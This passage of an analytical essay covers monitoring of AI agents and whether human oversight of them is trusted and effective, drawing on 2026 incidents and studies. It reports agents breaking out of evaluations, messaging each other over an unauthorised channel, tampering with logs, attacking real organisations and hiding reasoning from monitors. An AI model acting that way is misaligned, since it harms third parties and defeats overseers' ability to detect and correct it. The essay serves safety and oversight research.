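AISI found a similar trend in its own tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. One test measured the hardest mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. Before Astra, the best result was a problem that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. Astra solved one that would take about 40, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do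 this could probably also match an invoice to two orders and a credit note without writing any steps for a monitor to check.

In a simulated test where the monitor received only the models' actions, recent models also got past it more often than earlier ones did. They were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

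### How people noticed the 2026 incidents

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a service meant for software packages, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report describes three later alerts:

| Date | What the alert led staff to find | What OpenAI did |
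|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual network activity from a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the software package service | Took it offline, added restrictions, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and stopped the evaluations |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July concerned other activity, but the investigation turned up credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began.

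Limited coverage was only part of the problem. The monitors that read agents' reasoning weren't running on these evaluations, but another tool raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who received it let the work continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not know in early July how significant the messages between agents were, although another team had noticed such messages in May.

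METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents worked together (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the unauthorised message channel, according to Greenblatt's summary. A monitor that judged each environment separately would have received 1,200 individual runs, with no direct view of the group. Some agents also tried to tamper with logs, which is a good reason to keep a supervisor's records where no agent can change them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the review did not cover the staff's decisions on 27 June and 5 July.

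AISI had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in which the agents had internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. The team running the test started reviewing the agent's work within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

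The hour is a good response time, but it doesn't include the days before the alert. AISI detected the activity through general security monitoring, because it had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was small and depended on people being careful. In October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 attempted this.

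Much less is known about an incident at Meta in March. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, write that an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. They don't explain who noticed or how. The exposure was caught faster than the Hugging Face incident, but two hours is enough time for someone to copy the data.

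Monitoring worked much better at OpenAI in September, when a model got onto the internet during training through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The training run was still in progress, so staff could intervene.

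Nobody can use these cases to calculate how often monitoring works, because they include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. A company also has more reason to publicise an early catch than a miss that nobody else knows about. The Hugging Face and AISI incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, so they are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

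Searching old records can find some of the missing incidents. Anthropic first scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan selected. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This is reassuring about unauthorised internet access. But all four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them again is weak evidence that the search would find a different kind of incident. Claude would also not have reviewed a harmful run that left no sign of internet access.

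### What the developers changed

OpenAI's most useful change may be the rule in its August plan that responders should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let the evaluation continue. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system that the company published on 29 October. Simple classifiers called activation probes check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and if it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, according to Diario TI, the system also compares the agent's record with network logs, which don't come from the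 agent.

OpenAI uses the reviewer model without first running the probes for its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That may be often enough for a long training run, but the building firm's assistant could work through the whole inbox in that time.

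OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The test was useful but easy, since OpenAI had already studied the incident closely. The alert would have prevented the break-in only if staff had acted on it, and they had not acted on an alert on 27 June.

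Some gaps remained at the end of October. Outside the most advanced training, alerts reached people only during working hours, so one raised on a Friday evening could wait until Monday. The reviewer model reads internal coding traffic, but alerts to people were switched off for it, so that traffic was monitored but nobody would necessarily respond to a problem.

Anthropic also widened its monitoring in August. As of its risk report that month, the system reviewed transcripts after the agents had acted, using monitors less capable than the agents they checked. Guan and colleagues' results offer some support for this arrangement, because weaker monitors improved when they had more time to reason, especially if they could read the agent's reasoning. METR reviewed the risk report in October and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the strength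 of the safeguards. If that is right, the safeguards will have to improve as the models do.

AISI now requires staff to justify giving a test internet access, and is introducing monitors that can block actions while a test runs.

### The cost of watching everything

A company could close many of these gaps by recording and reviewing everything, but this is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractical, although they give no figures for the storage. The records are also scattered across companies. Even for the building firm, its AI provider might hold the reasoning, its mail provider the letters, and its bank the payments. A complete log would combine these records and contain a great deal of private information.

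Reviewing the records with another model adds to the computing bill. Anthropic's classifiers for detecting forbidden model outputs originally added about 23% to the cost of running the model. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the light check flagged. The saving is easy to reproduce with invented figures. If the light check costs 0.5%, the thorough check costs 23%, and 2% of traffic needs both, the total is:

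0.5% + 0.02 × 23% ≈ 1%

The thorough check can't catch anything that the light check lets through. To look for such misses, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that its probes pass to the reviewer model. The sample has a 5% chance of including a fault that happens once, but if the fault happens independently 50 times, the chance of including at least one case is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find a recurring mistake, such as an assistant regularly misreading credit notes, but it offers little protection against a single disastrous payment.

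Human reviewers are harder to scale than computing. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts can face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of professionals in monitoring centres report burnout. People who review agents may need even more expertise. Someone checking an alert from the bank's agent, for example, has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment about a customer or discriminated against them.

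Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that companies monitor high-risk agents more closely than low-risk ones. This is sensible for the building firm, which could check every payment before it goes out and review only a sample of the letters that confirm appointments. But the company has to know in advance where the risk is. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on coding agents rather than on research work such as the evaluations that led to the break-in. Anthropic likewise sampled very little of the kind of traffic in which its own cyber incidents occurred.

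## Do people trust a supervised agent more, and do they then watch it less?

Telling people that somebody checks an AI system doesn't reliably make them trust it more. Trust rose in some experiments, but in others it stayed the same or was slightly lower. There is clearer evidence that people who have to approve an agent's actions one at a time often stop reading them closely, even without a supervisor to reassure them.

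### Trust, delegation and reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. Delegation is the work a person hands over, and reliance is how much they act on the result without checking it. The owner of the building firm might say she doesn't trust her assistant, but let it pay every bill because she has no time to do it herself, and still check each payment before it goes out.

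*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) follows Lee and See (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Much later research builds on this definition. In Lee and See's account, trust depends on how people perceive the system's performance, process and purpose. For the assistant, these are how often it pays the right bills, how it decides what to pay, and what its makers built it to do. A supervisor visibly changes the process, so it may raise the owner's trust even if the payments are no better than before. The result would be overtrust, which leads people to rely on a system too much, whereas undertrust leads them to refuse help they could use.

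People tend to rely on an AI more when they say they trust it more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions by how much they had last said they trusted an AI assistant. At higher levels of trust, people accepted its help more often, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the task. They also relied on it more when they shouldn't have (0.50 to 0.78). These correlations use the average for each level of trust, which removes much of the variation between people, so stated trust probably predicts one person's next decision much less well.

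People can also rely on a system they don't trust. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily users of chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore. One had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it made her more capable overall. Another user, a medical student who had received a made-up figure, said the chatbot couldn't break his trust because he had never trusted it. The study covered only daily users, so it missed people who had stopped using chatbots because of such errors, and a chatbot's mistakes are easier to undo than an agent's. Still, the interviews are a good reason not to treat growing use of agents as proof of growing trust.

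A supervisor may also change what the owner has to trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes advice, which people can accept or reject case by case, from delegation, as in a self-driving car, where they have to decide whether to trust the system as a whole. An owner who approves each payment is treating the agent's proposals as advice, but once a supervisor approves payments for her, she is delegating and has much less information to judge by.

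The owner is a user, but other people deal with agents as operators who review them for an employer, executives who set the policy, regulators, or members of the public affected by the results. We can infer little about one group from evidence about another, and for executives and regulators the evidence is mostly about rules rather than attitudes.

*The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026) reports a survey by JumpCloud, which sells IT management software. The share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let agents take such actions with no person involved rose from 11% to 26%. JumpCloud benefits if readers find this alarming. Even an impartial survey of this kind couldn't show that executives trusted agents more than before, because cost or competition could produce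 the same change. It also couldn't show whether the agents were reliable enough to justify the extra freedom. Some organisations may have replaced the human reviewer with a software supervisor rather than removing supervision altogether.

The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by researchers who study the subject, lawmakers expect that oversight both to reduce risks and to encourage people to adopt AI. The essay questions whether one effect follows from the other.

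### Students and an agent that sent email

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students worked with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5. The averages were:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask before acting |
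|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as a risk, and 18 said they wanted a preview. One admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to read it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the work was competent but regrets that the agent went ahead without asking.

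The students' trust therefore depended on the task. Few wanted the agent to ask before checking their assignment files, even though submitting the wrong one could lower their grade, so high stakes alone don't explain the pattern. The difference may be that the agent only recommended a file, which the student could check before submitting, whereas an email goes to somebody else and can't be taken back. If so, the building firm's owner would want to approve letters and payments but would happily let the assistant search the inbox by itself.

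The study can't confirm the explanation. Students also thought the agent had done worst on the email, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the writing. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The students all came from one university, although less technical users might well be even more cautious.

The study's most important limit as evidence about supervision is that no student used a version of the agent that asked before acting. Afterward, students strongly agreed that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5) and that they would use such an agent with the right safeguards (4.45). But they stated these preferences before experiencing regular approvals, and approving dozens of commands in an afternoon is much more tedious than approving one email to a professor.

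### Telling people about the oversight

A direct test would give everyone the same system and vary only what they are told about who checks it. In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with AI when a person was involved. They may expect that person to catch mistakes, explain the decision, change it on request, or take the blame.

More recent experiments fit this less well. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), participants read the same investment report but were told it came from a person, an AI whose workings were hidden, an AI whose workings were visible, or an AI supervised by a person. The report's credibility differed only slightly between the four groups, though it was lowest for the supervised AI, and the label had no effect on investment. A second experiment suggests an explanation, because credibility seemed to depend most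 on whether readers inferred that somebody competent had reviewed the work before they saw it. The term "human-supervised" may not convey that, since it doesn't specify what the supervisor knows or does.

*Balancing automation and discretion* tested members of the public who used a self-service kiosk to renew an identity card and apply for social housing. They dealt with an AI alone, an AI supervised by a person, or a person advised by an AI. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. But the study had only 43 participants, about 14 per arrangement, so it would probably have detected only a very large difference. In interviews, participants valued human involvement if it was more than symbolic.

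Tausch and colleagues tested assurances that don't involve anyone watching the system. They asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an automated financial adviser. Some were told nothing about its quality, some that a reliable agency had certified it as unbiased, and some that mathematical methods had proved it would always take the customer's preferences into account. A proof covers every possible input, so it is far stronger evidence than a certificate, and the researchers expected it to earn the most trust, but it had almost no effect. The paper suggests that people may have invested more with the proven adviser, but its abstract gives median investments of €50,000 and €65,000 out of a sum of €10,000, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

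Participants reacted much more strongly when they learned whether the investment had succeeded or failed. This is poor calibration, because a single outcome can reflect luck rather than the quality of the adviser. It suggests that people may judge a runtime supervisor by the failures and interruptions they happen to see, and largely ignore published detection rates.

Certificates have sometimes worked better. In the three studies of *Beyond Black Boxes*, a simple certification label raised both trust in an AI system and people's intention to use it. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found that people given no label about data security and privacy reported an intermediate level of trust, so a label could raise or lower it. Tausch and colleagues mention the possibility that a label may help only when people start out distrusting the system, and add nothing once their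 trust has passed a certain point. That would reconcile these findings with the null results, but testing it would require measuring people's trust before they see the label.

Trust may also depend on who has control. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* distinguishes user control from approval by a supervisor, and cites earlier work in which people who could adjust an algorithm's recommendations trusted and followed it more. The building firm's owner might therefore prefer a supervisor whose rules she can edit, even if her AI provider runs a better one that she can't see.

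In all of these experiments, the assurance came from a person, a certificate or a proof. None tested software that watches an agent while it works, so they apply to runtime supervisors only by analogy. Software might inspire less trust than a competent reviewer, or more than one people suspect isn't paying attention.

### How closely people check

The students wanted to approve important actions. Users of Claude Code have been able to do this for some time, and they now approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

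A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% of them were fine. The planted commands in Anthropic's study are better evidence of carelessness, because testers should have refused all of them but refused only 13.6%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but people evidently do read a request when it covers a meaningful piece of work instead of a single command.

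Experience seems to make people less inclined to approve each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. The data come from an Anthropic study of real use. Experienced users in that study also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users may have learned when the agent needs watching. They may also be the people it happened to work well for, since those it let down are less likely to keep using it. Interruption counts can't show how far each explanation holds without a record of the mistakes that nobody interrupted.

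Interviews give some idea of what developers do instead of reading closely. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Because the agent's code was hard to review, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means relying on the tests instead of the agent, and the tests also have to be correct.

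Researchers call it automation bias when people accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, as the building firm's owner would if she approved a payment to an account she knew was closed. They call it complacency when people stop monitoring a machine that usually works, as she would if she never opened the payment. Experts are susceptible too. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination it was supposed to prevent.

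An owner can become inattentive because the supervisor rarely raises an alarm and she gets used to doing nothing, or because it raises so many false alarms that she learns to dismiss them. Even an accurate supervisor can raise many false alarms when bad actions are rare. An alarm she has learned to ignore may be worse than none, since she still believes the supervisor will warn her.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

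*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the problem goes beyond tired users and that "oversight degrades the overseer". To catch an agent's mistakes, a person has to know the work, follow what the agent is doing, and think critically about it. All three require practice, which the agent takes away. Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are for the rare moment when they have to step in.

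At the building firm, the assistant might handle the invoices for a year and then ask the owner about one that covers two orders and subtracts a credit from a third. She used to deal with invoices like this every month, but now she has to remember how the credits work, find out what the assistant has already paid, and decide before the merchant stops deliveries.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it to train later versions. A tired user approves whatever is short, confident and easy to skim, so the next agent produces more text like that, which makes its mistakes harder to notice. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the training rewards approval even though the goal is correct work.

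The paper makes an argument and presents no new data. Some of the evidence it cites is only loosely related to agents, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. This evidence makes the worry plausible, but it doesn't show how much worse an experienced reviewer becomes at catching an agent's errors after a year, or whether the effect outweighs what the agent does well.

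The natural reply is that people shouldn't be reading routine requests in the first place. If software reviews the ordinary actions, people can save their attention for the few that matter. Anthropic made this case when it turned auto mode on by default, and in October it extended automated review to most of its other Claude apps. The company's strongest evidence concerns what people were catching before. Its totals imply the following results for the 1,053 planted commands:

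| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they rarely caught what the classifier missed. The study did not test whether people read more carefully when they receive fewer requests. But testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they were likely to be very tired, so a lighter workload may not be enough.

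Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, as graded by a model, appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of work people do in each. The result still counts against the idea that manual approval was providing strong protection.

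Mitchell and colleagues agree with more of this than their title suggests. Their proposals include automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgment, and rules that reserve human approval for decisions that do. Automated review is very likely an improvement for the users in Anthropic's comparison, who were already clicking "approve" without reading. But Mitchell and colleagues ask whether people will still be able to make the difficult decisions after years of not making the easy ones, and a single session with paid testers can't show whether they will.

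Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who already divides his work as the reply recommends. He keeps three or four sessions running in auto mode and checks in when he needs to, but when the work affects other teams, he switches auto mode off and reviews each action himself. The students made a similar distinction for actions that reach other people. This is a company's account of a satisfied customer, so it shows that the arrangement is possible but isn't evidence that it is common.

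### When extra trust cancels the benefit

In-Mind illustrates how oversight can increase trust without improving reliability. Suppose an AI system diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, doctors diagnose 80% correctly, and a hospital has its doctors review every AI diagnosis. If the doctors never overrule the system, accuracy stays at 90%, and if they always substitute their own judgment, it falls to 80%. Accuracy rises above 90% only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Patients can't see which of these is happening, and they may trust the hospital more in every case because they assume that the doctor can explain the diagnosis and would have caught a mistake.

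A software supervisor could have the same effect. The word "checked" beside each payment would show the owner that the supervisor had run, but not whether it had read the supplier's record or only the invoice. Even if the supervisor catches errors, the owner can lose the benefit by checking less herself.

How much less she can afford to check depends on how good she was before. Let *h* be the share of errors that she caught by herself, and *d* the share that the supervisor prevents. Without the supervisor, a share 1 − *h* of the errors got through. With it, a share 1 − *d* gets past the supervisor, and she then catches some of those. To be no worse off than before, the share of them that she has to catch is:

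required share = (*h* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

The owner caught seven in ten errors before she installed a supervisor that halved the number of errors, so *h* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.5. To let through no more bad payments than before, she must still catch 40% of the remaining errors. Checking one payment in ten, she would catch about 7% of those errors, which is why more bad payments went out after she installed the supervisor.

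If the supervisor alone catches more than the person did, the formula gives a negative number, and the person could stop checking without making things worse. This was true of the testers in Anthropic's study. But someone who used to catch 95% of such commands would still have to catch about 55% of those the classifier let through to do as well as before. Anthropic likewise says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who carefully approves every action. The formula holds only if the remaining errors are no harder to spot than the original ones. The supervisor will probably remove the obvious mistakes first, so the person would have to read more carefully than before to catch the same share.

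So the same supervisor can help a careless user but harm a careful one, who also has the most time to save by watching the agent less.

### Keeping people attentive

The simplest remedy is to tell people what the system gets wrong, but general warnings don't seem to be enough. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu (2025), in which non-programmers often missed critical flaws in AI-written data analyses even after being explicitly warned that the AI makes mistakes. More specific signals may work better. Dhanorkar and colleagues point to research in which an AI that expressed its uncertainty in words reduced overreliance. Explaining the agent's reasoning can also increase misplaced trust, though, because people may take the existence of an explanation as a reason to trust the agent.

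Anthropic has published auto mode's limits, including its 17% miss rate on real cases of overreach, and recommends that users review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service themselves. This is more candid than just saying that actions are "checked". Anthropic has not published evidence on whether users who read about the limits change what they check.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest interfaces that make it harder to approve something without thinking. For example, the owner could write down which bills she expects to pay before she sees the assistant's list. Earlier research on AI advice found that such measures reduce overreliance, but that people may like the resulting systems less. A company that designs for customer satisfaction could therefore remove the feature that kept its customers' trust in line with the product's reliability.

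They also suggest planting known errors for reviewers to find. If a reviewer starts missing them, the employer can arrange a break, a change of task or more training. Anthropic's study shows that planted errors can reveal inattention that nobody would notice from approval rates. It doesn't show whether people pay more attention when they know some errors are planted. They might read everything more carefully, or learn to recognise the planted errors and relax about the rest.

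The building firm's owner could have errors planted to test whether she still catches the 40% she needs to. They would have to be added after the supervisor's check, because the formula concerns errors the supervisor has let through. Suppose her accountant slips in 20 false invoices over a few months and she catches 12. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so she still couldn't quite rule out being worse off than before she had a supervisor.

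An employer could also measure how long reviewers spend on each request. If they take less time while approving just as much, or no longer slow down for complicated actions, they have probably stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers who know about the target can meet it by waiting before they click. Regular practice without the AI avoids that problem and might preserve the skills that Bainbridge worried about. The owner could process one morning's invoices herself each month. This would use up some of the time she bought the assistant to save, and no trial with agents has yet shown how many mornings would be enough.

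## What study would show that supervision works and that trust in it is deserved?

A convincing study would measure an agent's behaviour and people's trust in it at the same time, with and without a working supervisor. Most experiments so far have measured only one of the two, and nobody appears to have measured both in a trial with real participants. The following design is therefore a proposal, although most of its parts come from published work.

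### A trial with three arms

Researchers would recruit people who do the paperwork for small firms and give each of them an assistant like the building firm's, with a simulated inbox and bank account. Chance would decide which of three versions a participant gets:

- *No supervisor*: the assistant works by itself, and the participant can check any payment or letter before it goes out.
- *Working supervisor*: a supervisor also judges each payment and letter, holds those it objects to, and marks the rest as "checked".
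- *Display only*: every payment and letter carries the same "checked" mark, but no supervisor is running.

The display-only version is a placebo that shows how people behave when they believe a supervisor is protecting them. It has to stay in simulation, because an owner who relied on a fake supervisor for real bills could lose money. Participants should agree beforehand that the researchers may withhold some information, and learn the truth afterwards. The display wouldn't perfectly match that of a working supervisor, which sometimes visibly holds a payment. A fourth arm, with a working supervisor and no display, would help separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the display, but it would add a third to the cost.

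Every job would go to all three arms, with a different participant each time, so that no arm gets easier bills. The researchers would record five outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the right supplier gets the right amount once, and the customer gets a correct answer |
| Violations | Wrong or unauthorised actions that reach the participant, and those that finally go out |
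| User burden | Questions the participant has to answer, and minutes spent |
| Stated trust | A questionnaire before the participant sees the display, and again at intervals |
| Reliance | How many actions the participant opens before approving them, and how many wrong ones they catch |

Olieslagers and colleagues recorded the first three for Fo with and without its guardrails, but used a model in place of a human user. Tausch and colleagues varied what people were told about a financial adviser, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands in the sessions of paid testers. Those testers lost nothing by approving a bad command, so the trial should pay participants a bonus that shrinks with every wrong payment. People who didn't build the supervisor should write the faults, and the graders shouldn't know which arm a run came from. A 50-task pilot would show whether the supervisor is worth a full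 trial.

### Reading the results

Suppose that 40 in every 1,000 jobs produce a wrong action when there is no supervisor. Participants catch 70% of these, so 12 go out. A working supervisor might stop half of the 40 and leave 20 for the participant to catch. The final number then depends on how carefully participants still check. With invented figures, the wrong actions that go out per 1,000 jobs might be:

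| Result | No supervisor | Working supervisor | Display only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real benefit | 12 | 7 | 14 |
| No benefit | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| False assurance | 12 | 18 | 36 |

If the benefit is real, participants who see the "checked" mark still catch 65% of the wrong actions that reach them. If the assurance is false, they catch only 10%, so more bad payments go out than before even though the supervisor works as intended. If there is no benefit, the supervisor stops nothing and participants check as they did before.

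The 7 would count as a real benefit only if the assistant also finished about as much legitimate work and asked few extra questions. If stated trust also rose, the added trust would be deserved, at least on average. If trust stayed the same, the supervisor would still be worth installing, but advertising it as a way to win people's trust would be wrong.

If even a useful supervisor broke down without anyone noticing, its users would be worse off than if they had never had one. Only the display-only arm can reveal this risk. In the top row, people with a fake check let through 14 wrong actions, slightly more than the 12 that people with no supervisor let through.

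Participants may well trust a fake supervisor as much as a working one. This wouldn't prove that they are gullible, because someone who handles 20 jobs would see an average of 0.8 wrong actions without a supervisor and 0.4 with one, and nobody can judge reliability from a difference that small. The researchers would have to assess calibration across the whole arm, by testing whether participants reduced their checking more than the supervisor's real effect justified.

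### How many runs the trial needs

Let *p*₁ be the share of jobs that go wrong in one arm and *p*₂ the share in another. The number of independent runs needed in each arm is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell a violation rate of 4% from one of 2%:

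*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0196) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

That is about 46 violations in one arm and 23 in the other. A larger difference takes fewer runs to detect. Detecting the difference between Fo's violation rates of 11.6% and 5.8% would take about 370 independent runs per arm, but Wajo had about 172, and those were repeats of only 60 tasks.

Runs handled by the same person are not independent, because a careless participant will be careless in most of them. If each participant handles *m* runs, and the correlation between two runs handled by one person is *ρ*, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many runs as it would if they were independent. With 20 runs each and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each arm needs about 2,220 runs and 111 participants. If trust ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, 111 people per arm would be enough to detect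 a difference of about 0.4 points.

Giving every arm the same jobs can reduce the number of jobs needed. In the best case, the supervised assistant goes wrong only on jobs where the unsupervised one also does, and about 390 jobs would be enough. Agents vary from run to run, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

The 1,140 runs are enough to compare how often wrong actions reach the participant. Wrong actions that finally go out are rarer, and detecting a difference between 12 and 7 per 1,000 runs takes about 5,900 runs per arm, before any allowance for careless participants. The researchers could reduce that number by planting more faults. If 10% of jobs went wrong without a supervisor instead of 4%, and everything else stayed in proportion, about 2,300 runs per arm would be enough. But people who meet an error in one job out of ten will probably read more carefully than a real owner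 does.

Showing that the supervisor does not reduce the share of jobs completed also takes many runs. For an assistant that completes 70% of its jobs, ruling out a loss of four percentage points takes about 2,060 runs per arm, nearly twice as many as detecting the drop in violations. A study large enough to show a safety benefit may therefore be too small to rule out such a loss.

### Harms too rare to count

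Counting failures is impractical for the worst harms because they are so rare. If a supervisor cut the rate of ruinous payments from one in 10,000 jobs to one in 20,000, a trial would need about 470,000 jobs per arm to detect the difference.

Researchers can answer part of the question by planting faults. If they stage 60 ruinous payments in simulation and the supervisor stops all of them, its miss rate for faults of that kind is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. The test doesn't show how often such faults occur in real work, or whether the real ones resemble the planted ones. The firm needs an argument to address these unknowns. It might point out that the bank refuses any payment above £2,000, so no single mistake can empty the account, whatever the assistant and its supervisor do.

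Past failures are a natural source of planted faults. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused internal use of a model built to work for long periods because it took unwanted actions that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI then trained the model to follow instructions better over long runs, gave users a clearer view of its work, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the run. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity.

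This evidence is useful but weaker than a trial. OpenAI acknowledges that the model did not always attempt the same action in the replay. A replay also covers only failures that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. But it had changed the model and the monitor at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from supervision.

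### When a result expires

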